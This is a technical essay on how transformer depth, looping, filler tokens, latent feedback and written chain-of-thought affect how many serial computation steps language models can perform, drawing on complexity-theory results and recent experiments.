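Extra width helped far less than extra layers. With six layers, each doubling of the width let the model follow only about seven more shuffles. According to the fitted line, a 24-layer model of width 512 could follow about 310 shuffles. If the trend for width continued, a six-layer model would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match that. This estimate extrapolates a long way from four widths, but it is consistent with the theory that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with *n*.

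The results on five cups confirm that width is a poor substitute for depth, but they also show that a little depth can be enough for a long chain of dependent steps if the steps can be merged. The steps in P-complete problems don't appear to merge this way, and logarithmic depth won't solve these problems unless every problem in P can be solved quickly in parallel.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

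Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof that transformers with several layers fail at a task, without assuming that any two complexity classes differ. In their task, the prompt contains *L* large tables. The result of each lookup, together with a number from the question, determines which entry to read in the next table. A transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do this with very little width. With only *L* layers it fails whenever

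*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(1/16^*L*),

where *H* is the number of attention heads (units that each read the text in their own way), *d* is how many numbers each head handles, and *p* is the number of bits in each. A single missing layer therefore raises the width needed from almost nothing to a power of *n*.

The tree method doesn't help here, because in a language model each token can attend only to earlier ones. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order of use, with the longest first. The tokens of a long table can't attend to the later tokens that determine which entry is needed, and there are too few later tokens to hold all its entries. In an encoder, a kind of transformer where every token can attend to every other, the same task takes only about log *L* layers. So the bound depends on the restriction on attention as well as on the length of the chain. *Language models can learn implicit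 multi-hop reasoning* (2025) adds that nobody has proved a similar bound for simpler chains, in which each lookup depends only on the previous result.

The theorem has no practical bearing on existing models. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be before the bound applied to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers. The required number of tokens has more than 10^34 digits. Even for a one-layer model of the same width, the formula requires about 10^76 tokens. Chen and colleagues proved that one layer can make an enormous difference on some task if the input is long enough, but their theorem doesn't show that any particular model has too few layers for any particular job.

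### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* separates parallel from serial problems using the class TC, which allows much deeper circuits than TC0. Circuits in TC can have a polynomial number of gates and a depth of at most some fixed power of log *n*. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. The five-cup problem is therefore parallel, since its depth is only log *n*, though an appendix calls it serial in a "weaker, logarithmic sense". The circuit value problem is inherently serial if TC is smaller than P, which the researchers assume.

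The hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Its formal version lists four problems as inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering.

The support for these four is uneven. Rule 110 is one of the simplest cellular automata, which are systems like the Game of Life. Its row of black and white cells evolves by eight rules, yet it can imitate any computer. Predicting the state of a cell after *n* rounds is P-complete, so this problem has a shortcut only if every problem in P has one.

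The argument that mathematical questions are P-complete is less rigorous. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and note that each one resembles a small circuit in which some quantities depend on others. But a problem can be P-complete only if its instances grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so their depth is bounded by a constant. Kurtulush also labels GSM8K P-complete, though only as a rough guide for predicting where written reasoning helps. When a second language model sorted the individual questions into the finer types behind those labels, the agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and Kurtulush had aimed for at least 0.7.

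### Where the theorems stop

All these results except the experiments describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. At realistic sizes, a problem that counts as parallel can need more sequential steps than an inherently serial one. For an input of a million items, log2 *n* is about 20, so a parallel problem with depth (log2 *n*)^5 needs about 3.2 million steps, while a serial problem with depth *n* needs a million. Merrill and Sabharwal said from the start that their negative results leave open whether a transformer can solve the same problems easily when *n* is small.

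The theorems also concern worst cases. A problem is outside TC0 if constant-depth circuits fail on some of its instances, even if they succeed on nearly all those that arise in practice. Liu and Lee (2026) proved in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that tracking five or more identical objects in video is NC1-complete. But many of the 189 real cup-game recordings they examined from a standard test had giveaways such as transparent or mismatched cups. A model can then find the right cup by its looks, which takes constant depth. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set and 31% on the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing would give 33%.

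The theorem does not explain that failure, because three cups are too few for it to apply. The models that Liu and Lee tested on their own synthetic videos also failed with two cups, often because they misperceived which cups had moved.

Whether a problem requires serial computation can also depend on how exact the answer must be. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues grant that an approximate parallel solution to a serial problem may be good enough in practice. Their companion page gives the example of air in a room, where predicting every particle's position is serial but predicting the temperature and pressure isn't. Approximation doesn't always help, however. A rough answer about five cups is of little use, and Liu, Preechakul and colleagues construct decision problems in which even a nearly optimal policy is inherently serial.

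The paper lists other limitations. The distinction between serial and parallel problems disappears if TC equals P. A problem that is serial in the worst case may be parallel on average. More experiments are also needed to measure how much real tasks gain from extra serial steps.

They add that for problems harder than P, the main obstacle is the total work. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best plan is to try all of the roughly 10^30 possibilities. This takes very little depth, because every check can run at the same time, but no one could build that many processors. Lunt's obstacle is of this kind. A deeper network wouldn't remove it, but a learned shortcut that discards most of the plans might.

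### What a practical version would have to show

To make the claim apply to real models, someone would have to define the size of the task and the standard of success. They would then have to show that every circuit small enough to build needs more depth for that task than the model has, on the cases that arise in practice and at the accuracy users need. They would also have to rule out learned shortcuts, including those that rely on work done during training. If the claim covers a model's whole answer rather than one forward pass, they would have to count the steps the model writes down.

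Marcus's scrambling example comes close for a single pass, since it takes far more rounds than GPT-3's limit allows. But this assumes there is no shortcut, and although cryptographers haven't found one, nobody has proved that none exists. For most tasks a proof is unlikely soon, since mathematicians can't yet show even that TC0 is smaller than P.

Experiments can supply weaker evidence of the same kind. Merrill and Sabharwal's line for five objects predicts how many more layers a longer sequence will need, and anyone can check this on a deeper model. To make a similar prediction for planning, nanotechnology or markets, researchers would first have to specify the input, what counts as a correct answer, and how the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the problem, none of which the four premises specify.

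## What models compute without writing steps out

The theorems don't establish how much a model of realistic size can do in a few thousand serial steps. Researchers can test this by making models answer immediately, without written reasoning, and seeing how hard a question they can handle. They express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

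### Time horizons without written reasoning

A 2026 suite for testing what models compute without writing steps out has 37 benchmarks, which range from arithmetic and chess puzzles to science exams and questions about computer code. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, so the model has one forward pass to produce it. The other six require a longer answer, such as a program. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, corrected for guessing, against the time each problem takes a person, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

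GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 3 minutes by this method, with an uncertainty interval from under one minute to about an hour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, the fitted curve gives 2.5 hours, but resampling the data gives a median of 7.2 hours and an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The suite has too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail, and without those failures the data barely constrain the curve.

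The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Dropping the saturated benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes. The testers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

One commenter objected that the narrower interval comes mostly from the assumed zeros. Astra's success doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer, and it might well complete about half of new tasks that take people two to four hours. The commenter concluded only that Astra's time horizon, if it has a well-defined one, is probably above 8 minutes. The testers' own checks also show how much the assumption affects the result. With a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, the estimated time horizon is 1.6 hours.

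There may be no single correct estimate. Separate estimates for 16 benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an AI agent's recorded actions whether it is misbehaving. The median is only two or three minutes, but it excludes everything Astra has mastered. The raw scores are easier to interpret. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher.

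| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Chess puzzles contain many recurring patterns that a model can learn, whereas a hard sudoku or KenKen usually requires a series of eliminations specific to that grid. The scores fit the idea that single-pass ability grows fastest on problems that have shortcuts, but two number puzzles are weak evidence.

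### How ability can grow when depth hardly does

OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's best models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so depth alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. More training can teach a model more shortcuts, and a wider model can do more computation in parallel. A model can also learn to use more of its layers.

Two researchers fine-tuned an early-2024 version of GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples of the task) to answer with only a number. It learned to apply a function listed in the prompt about six times in a row, each time to the previous result, and to carry out five alternating additions and multiplications. It failed on longer sequences of either kind. But it learned to add about 50 numbers with no obvious limit, presumably because it could add many of them at the same time.

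Steps in the two harder tasks can also be merged in pairs, like the swaps of the five cups, so in principle GPT-3.5 could have done many more steps with the same layers, but it evidently didn't learn how. It also didn't get more done in total when the researchers gave it two problems at once. Commenters suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes a model only slightly. If so, more thorough training might have worked better.

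Astra followed chains of ten lookups without error. A model can do this in four rounds instead of ten if each round doubles the distance covered, as in the treasure hunt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra uses this method.

### Joining two facts

Researchers call "What is the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana?" a two-hop question, because the model has to identify the city before it can look up the spelling. Any large model has far more depth than two sequential lookups require, but models without written reasoning often get such questions wrong even when they answer each half correctly on its own.

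Models trained on general text are slow to learn to link facts without writing the steps out. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models read three birth years, three sentences linking people born in the same year, and a question that requires following one link to a birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers inserted 500 tokens of background text. None of the other designs they tried did the task reliably either.

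Part of the difficulty is where in the network each fact becomes available. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the model often retrieves the linking fact (here, the city) but its later layers don't use it. An experiment by Biran and colleagues, described in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), suggests why. They copied the state of a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model processed it again, and this corrected up to 66% of the answers that had been wrong.

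So a model can store both facts and have plenty of layers, yet retrieve the city only after the layers that could have used it. Adding layers would help if the later ones also stored the second fact. Running the same layers twice would help more directly.

### Filler tokens

A tester can insert filler, which is text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, before the model answers. If accuracy rises, the model has probably used the extra positions to compute something. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. It also reports that small transformers could learn to use filler with special training on tasks that split into parallel parts.

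Later models benefit from filler without such training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues then tested two large open models. The table gives the models' accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two remembered numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
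| Last-letter questions like the one about Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Brauer and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek V3 had to add two remembered facts, the first number appeared at the early filler dots and the second at later ones, and the sum formed in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers were usually present and only the sum was missing. On a simpler task, adding a given number to one remembered fact, the researchers copied the stored states of the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the model was using those states.

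A model's longest chain of sequential steps is still one pass through its layers, however many filler tokens (such as dots) it is given. The dots are the same for every question, so they carry no result back to the first layer.

Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so only the positions after the end of the question can take all of it into account. Without filler, there are very few such positions. Adding 100 dots provides 100 more, and each can retrieve a fact or compute part of the result. This would also explain why filler placed before the question didn't help in these tests. Greenblatt found that repeating the question also helps, and every word of the second copy can attend to the whole of the first.

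The dots helped most with the equations, even though solving them is a sequential task. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without dots, but were spread over more positions when dots were present. Evidently the forward pass was already deep enough for these equations, but without dots the model had too few positions to solve them reliably.

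Filler tokens help some models much more than others. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 72% to 82% on multiplying four-digit numbers and from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. In a separate test, 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice exams even for small open models, although some kinds of filler made some of these models much worse.

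Some of these gains may not come from extra computation on the question. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, and the filler still improved accuracy on multiplication. They suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention. Filler helped much less than letting the model write out its reasoning. Neither of the two kinds of further training they tried gave Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler.

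### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times for each token, gains depth without extra parameters. If the model finds a linking fact late in the first pass, looping also means that earlier layers can use it in the second.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Two process the input, four form a block that repeats, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, more than GPT-3's 96. They varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that users could choose the number later. They also fed the processed input back in at every repetition to keep the loop stable.

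The gains depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the finished model scored 0% with one repetition and 42% with 32. It wrote out its steps in both cases, so looping supplemented written reasoning. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending for a short passage, the score stopped improving after about eight repetitions. The model was hardly usable with a single repetition, so the rise from 0% exaggerates what looping adds. A better comparison is with a matching model that Geiping and colleagues trained to use the block only once. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the matching model scored 2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10%, but the looped model had used far more computation.

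Training took about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would need on the same text. Two earlier attempts failed, one because the model ended up with the same internal state for every token and the other because it learned to ignore the loop. The finished model was weak on factual knowledge. It scored 31% on MMLU, a broad exam, while an ordinary model with twice the parameters and more than three times the training text scored 50%.

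Looping mainly saves memory. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs about half the layer parameters of a 44-layer model but does nearly as much computation and stores just as many intermediate results for earlier tokens. Its developers stopped at two rounds because a third helped little and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes.

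The fairest test of looping, or running layers more than once, holds the computation per token equal. Raschka describes one from September 2026, called SMELT, in which researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, narrowed the model to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. They estimated that the looped models needed 7 to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. This saving is useful but small next to the millionfold gap that Lunt guessed at. Text prediction may understate the benefit for tasks that need depth. In another experiment Raschka reports, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics.

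### Feeding the last layer back

Another approach changes what passes from one token to the next. An ordinary model feeds the written token back to its first layer and discards its last-layer state of perhaps several thousand numbers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that the written token carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

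Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the token during reasoning and uses the last-layer state directly as the next input. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups it with pause tokens, a form of filler that models learn in training, because both have a fixed depth per token and take up more context the longer the model reasons. But each Coconut step runs through all the layers again with the previous result as input, whereas a pause token returns nothing to the first layer. Ten Coconut steps therefore make the hidden chain of computation ten times as long. The drawback is that each step has to wait for the previous one during training too.

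Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and combine it with the last-layer state. They avoid most of the sequential training by running the whole text through the model up to three times, shifting the last-layer states one position to the right between runs. Single runs make up 75% of the training, double runs 22% and triple runs 3%, so the total is 1.28 times the usual computation, or 1.5 times with a heavier schedule. Without the triple runs, the states became unstable over long texts. After training, the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token the model writes.

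The experiments used models with 1 billion parameters. After 400 billion tokens of training and some instruction tuning, the version that needs less compute scored 71% on GSM8K with feedback and 68% with the feedback switched off. An ordinary model scored 68% after the same amount of text and 70% after a trillion tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the version with feedback scored 47%, while the ordinary model scored 45% after 400 billion tokens and 50% after a trillion.

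Wang and colleagues note that the depth available while writing is on the order of *L* × *T* layers with or without feedback. But feedback lets much more information through at each token boundary, and the model can reuse an intermediate result without putting it into words. In principle, this also keeps the model from running out of layers as it updates its picture of a situation, the problem that Mozer and colleagues described.

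The trained models probably don't use long hidden chains. Wang and colleagues took four written solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal states from the finished text in a few parallel runs instead of token by token. Three runs gave the same next-token prediction as token-by-token processing 99.88% of the time. Three runs through the layers should not have been able to reproduce a hidden computation that stretched across hundreds of tokens. Four solutions are a small sample, but the result suggests that the gains come from richer communication between nearby tokens.

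The advantage of feedback is also less clear than the headline gains imply. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar design with ordinary transformers of 60 to 778 million parameters. At a fixed model size, feedback saved up to 48% of the training compute, with the largest savings when there was plenty of text per parameter. But it used 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute per training token, and improved predictions only as much as having 1.10 to 1.19 times as many parameters would. According to the paper's fitted formula, spending the same training compute on a slightly larger ordinary model gives slightly better predictions, though that model takes more compute to run.

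Other researchers are trying to feed back more than the last layer's output. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets each part of a layer attend to what that layer and all deeper layers computed for the previous token.

### What is known about Astra's design

Pachocki was responding to a report in the technology publication The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn stated as fact that part of the model does this. He also wrote that OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, criticised the report as alarmist and said the company had limited how far it uses looping. That last remark seems to partly confirm the report. Pachocki's published statement about depth doesn't mention loops, however, and Raschka points out that it would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers just as well.

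OpenAI hasn't published how many layers Astra has, whether any of them repeat, or how often, though Pachocki promised more detail later. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to use some form of looping but credits its performance mainly to better training methods and data. Kahn, citing unnamed studies, says looped models use 50 to 90% less computing power, a far larger saving than the one in SMELT.

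Outsiders therefore can't tell what caused Astra's jump in performance when answering without written reasoning. Extra depth may have contributed to the perfect score on ten lookups. Training alone could also explain that score, since four rounds of doubling would fit easily into a model of GPT-4's presumed size.

### Whether a looped model is still a scaled transformer

For the theorems, a model that runs its layers a fixed number of times is an ordinary transformer with more layers and repeated parameters. Its attention, training text and training method are the same, and its depth is still constant. Nanbeige makes 44 passes through a layer and Ouro makes 192, so their forward passes still take thousands or low tens of thousands of serial steps. It seems reasonable to count these models as scaled transformers. They weaken the premise that scaling adds few steps, because developers can now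 add depth without adding parameters, but each extra round through the layers still increases the compute and delay per token.

The constant-depth bound does not cover a model that can run more rounds on longer inputs. In principle, such a model could track the five cups through a shuffle of any length, with the number of rounds growing only as log *n*. Designs that feed the last layer back differ even more from the original transformer. Like recurrent networks, they pass a hidden state from token to token, and they lose some of the parallel training that Merrill and Sabharwal suspected was the source of the limit.

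A sceptic can exclude all of these and limit the argument to the 2017 design. This preserves the premise about scaling but makes the conclusion less useful as a forecast, because Nanbeige and Ouro are already language models in the ordinary sense and Astra may be too.

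## What written steps and called programs add

Even the 2017 design contains a loop, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. With the five cups, a model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to an arrangement already in the text. A thousand swaps take a hundred times as much writing as ten, but the same number of layers.

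Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Models that wrote out intermediate steps and read them back solved it even with very few layers. Models trained to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. This suggests that written steps do more than give a model extra material to learn from.

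### How many written steps are enough

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit if it writes one token per gate. The model works through the gates in order, taking each one after the gates that feed it. For each gate, attention fetches the two input values from the original input or the text so far, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes the result. A circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens, however deep it is. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so polynomially many tokens are enough for all of P, including the P-complete problems.

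This construction needs a different transformer for each input length, because the circuit's wiring is stored in the signals that mark each token's position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoided this by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, so a computation of *t* steps takes *t* tokens. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back to the last time the machine was there to find the symbol at that position.

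They also proved a limit in the other direction. A chain of *t* tokens can do no more than a Turing machine does in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so polynomially long chains reach exactly P and nothing beyond it. (With no limit on length, a chain can imitate any Turing machine at all, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes.)

A very short chain adds almost nothing. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a wide, shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With log2 *n* tokens there are only *n* possible chains, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth.

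The table applies these results to an input of 1,000 tokens and a model that writes 100 tokens a second. It ignores constant factors.

| Written tokens | For *n* = 1,000 | Time | What comes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| log2 *n* | 10 | 0.1 seconds | Little or nothing beyond TC0 |
| *n* | 1,000 | 10 seconds | Any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as the five cups |
| *n*² | 1 million | 2.8 hours | Whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
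| *n*³ | 1 billion | 116 days | Anything a Turing machine does in *n*³ steps |

The premise about prompting is false in principle, because writing out the reasoning supplies the missing steps. The last row shows the limit of this, since Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer to be intractable in practice.

The proofs also idealise the transformer, mostly by assuming that attention can pick out tokens with perfect sharpness. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) got a similar result with ordinary attention and rounded numbers, but their model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the chain's length. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also warn that training may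 not find the necessary weights.

Transformers can learn to do some everyday mathematics by writing out the steps. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that five layers are enough to evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length step by step, and four are enough to solve systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers small by using remainders after division by a fixed prime. Without written steps, no fixed number of layers is enough unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, assuming that the complexity class TC0 is smaller than NC1. In their experiments, transformers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled longer problems than they had seen in training.

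### How long a chain has to be

Each written token takes time, so it matters how far a model can shorten its chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one earlier token. To decide whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones, such a model must write a number of tokens proportional to *n*. The proof fixes some of the bits so that every head attends to them. If the chain is too short, the model leaves at least one of the remaining bits unread, even though flipping that bit would change the correct answer.

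The same kind of bound holds for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers and for finding the median of *n* numbers. For multiplication, Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about *n* × log *n* tokens, much shorter than the roughly *n*² tokens the school method needs. When they trained ordinary transformers on the odd-or-even task with strings of up to 500 bits, they could leave out about two of every three written steps before accuracy suffered. In the simplified model, a chain of dots used in place of written steps would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

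In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) made a different simplifying assumption, that a model producing one token can use only a few bits of summary about the text before any given point, plus a few earlier tokens that it reads in full. Under this assumption, the number of tokens the model must write grows in proportion to the length of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. Following a chain of *k* lookups takes only *k* tokens, however long the text is.

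Real transformers aren't bound by either simplification. Attention can average over the whole text, so in theory one forward pass can tell whether ones outnumber zeros. In practice, though, models behave much as the bounds predict. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, 500 questions of each kind at six sizes, up to strings, lists and networks of 101 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to compare the ones and zeros in a string of 101 bits, and at the larger sizes it was right only about three times in four. Models could therefore use far fewer tokens, even where the number has to grow with the size of the problem.

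### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

The idea of letting a language model write out its working goes back to at least 2021. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed models' trouble with long sums partly to having to do them in one forward pass. They trained models to write intermediate results, such as the digits and carries of a long addition, into a "scratchpad". After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums. Models with one solved some of these longer sums, and larger models solved more.

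| Task, after training | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | 32% | 51% |
| Predicting the output of short synthetic programs | 20% | 42% |

The scratchpad didn't always help. With only 374 human-written programs to train on, the model predicted their results correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a large model reason in steps, without further training. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect without examples, by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that worked examples help even when the reasoning in them is wrong, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from writing steps. But the steps do need some content. When Wei and colleagues had a model write only dots,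 as many as the working would have needed, it did no better than when it answered immediately.

With OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, developers returned to training models to reason at length. Both models write a long chain of thought before every answer, so a user no longer has to ask for more steps on a harder question. Amiri and colleagues mention cases in which one task took millions of tokens. LeCun's objection to constant computation per token therefore applies to a shrinking part of what these systems do.

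### Eighteen bits per token

A written token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most about 18 bits. GPT-3's hidden state for one token at one layer takes up about 197,000 bits (12,288 numbers of 16 bits each), roughly 11,000 times as much. The true gap in information is hard to measure, because much of a hidden state may be redundant and predictable prose carries far less than 18 bits per token.

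How much the channel matters depends on the task. An arrangement of five cups is one of 120 possibilities, which takes 7 bits and fits easily into one token. An arrangement of a thousand cups takes about 8,500 bits, or at least 485 tokens. But a model following swaps among a thousand cups can write only the two cups that moved after each swap, because attention lets it look up the others further back in the text.

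Attention also lets the model read earlier hidden results at full width, but only in layers above the one that computed them. Suppose GPT-3 is checking a plan and, by layer 60, has formed a vague representation of something wrong with the third step. The remaining 36 layers can use this to choose the next word, perhaps "however". To analyse the problem in more than 36 further layers, the model first has to put it into words. A few words are enough for some results, but something like a judgement of thousands of positions at once would take many more.

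The feedback designs that return the last layer's state to the first remove most of this bottleneck, but so far they have brought only modest gains. This suggests that the narrow channel seldom limits models on today's tests, but the evidence is weak because the models were small and may not have learned to use a wider channel. Nye and colleagues suggested that the narrow channel even has an advantage, because rounding every intermediate result to a definite token keeps small errors from building up.

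### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use the same number of tokens for one long chain or many short ones. In a 100-layer model that writes 100 tokens a second, one chain of 32,000 tokens takes 320 seconds and runs through 3.2 million layers in order. Thirty-two chains of 1,000 tokens can run side by side in 10 seconds, but each runs through only 100,000 layers in order.

The long chain takes somewhat more computation than the short ones with the same total number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its chain. Attention covers about 512 million pairs of tokens in the long chain and about 16 million in total across the short ones, so this part of the computation is 32 times as large for the long chain.

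The short chains do well when each has some chance of reaching the answer. If each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, and a program can recognise a right answer, then at least one of 32 will succeed about 97% of the time. If the question needs 5,000 written steps in order, a chain of 1,000 tokens is too short to complete them, so each of the 32 can only guess. Taking a vote among them doesn't help, and in the terms of complexity theory it adds width but hardly any depth.

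*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses sudoku to make the same distinction. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack. Part of a hard puzzle does split up, though. A common way to solve one is to guess a number, follow the consequences and go back if they contradict each other, and different chains could follow different guesses at the same time. The paper also cites 2025 experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck and by Muennighoff and colleagues as evidence that longer chains improve results in practice.

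One test by Tomlinson and colleagues gives more direct evidence for a minimum length. They turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and required it to answer in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the list and network problems with 101 items, its accuracy was almost perfect with 200 words, but with 50 or 100 words it fell between guessing and the accuracy of a full chain. The test didn't include voting among many 50-word answers, which would have allowed a fair comparison using equal computation.

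Writing more steps than a problem needs may lower accuracy. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises with the length of the chain at first, then falls as errors accumulate. They also cite another analysis from the same year that found lower accuracy with longer chains in mathematics and science. The second correlation may only mean that models write more when a question is hard. Still, it is probably best to make each chain only as long as the dependent steps require and use the rest of a fixed budget for more chains.

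### What a day of writing amounts to

At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 8.64 million tokens in a day. If it has 100 layers, it runs 864 million layers in sequence. The table compares this with figures for a person and an ordinary processor, assuming that a neuron takes 5 milliseconds per step, that each layer has 84 serial steps, as in GPT-3, and that the processor runs at 3 billion cycles a second.

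| In one day | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| Human brain, neural steps | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| Language model, layers | 8.6 × 10^8 |
| Language model, serial steps | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| One processor core, cycles | 2.6 × 10^14 |

If each layer counts as a step, which is the closer match for a neural step, the model performs about 50 times as many steps in a day as a brain that never sleeps. This counts against any version of the argument that relies on the number of steps alone. A person can plan a campaign or design a microscope with far fewer steps than a language model has available, although the brain doesn't have to pass any of its results through an 18-bit token.

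The model's totals are proportional to its assumed speed. The earlier rough estimate of 20 milliseconds per token would halve them. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens a second would have ten times as many steps, but still far fewer than the processor.

Memory is a more awkward limit, because a model that can read a million tokens would fill its context window in less than three hours of writing. The text may become hard to use long before then. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become unreliable over long sequences.

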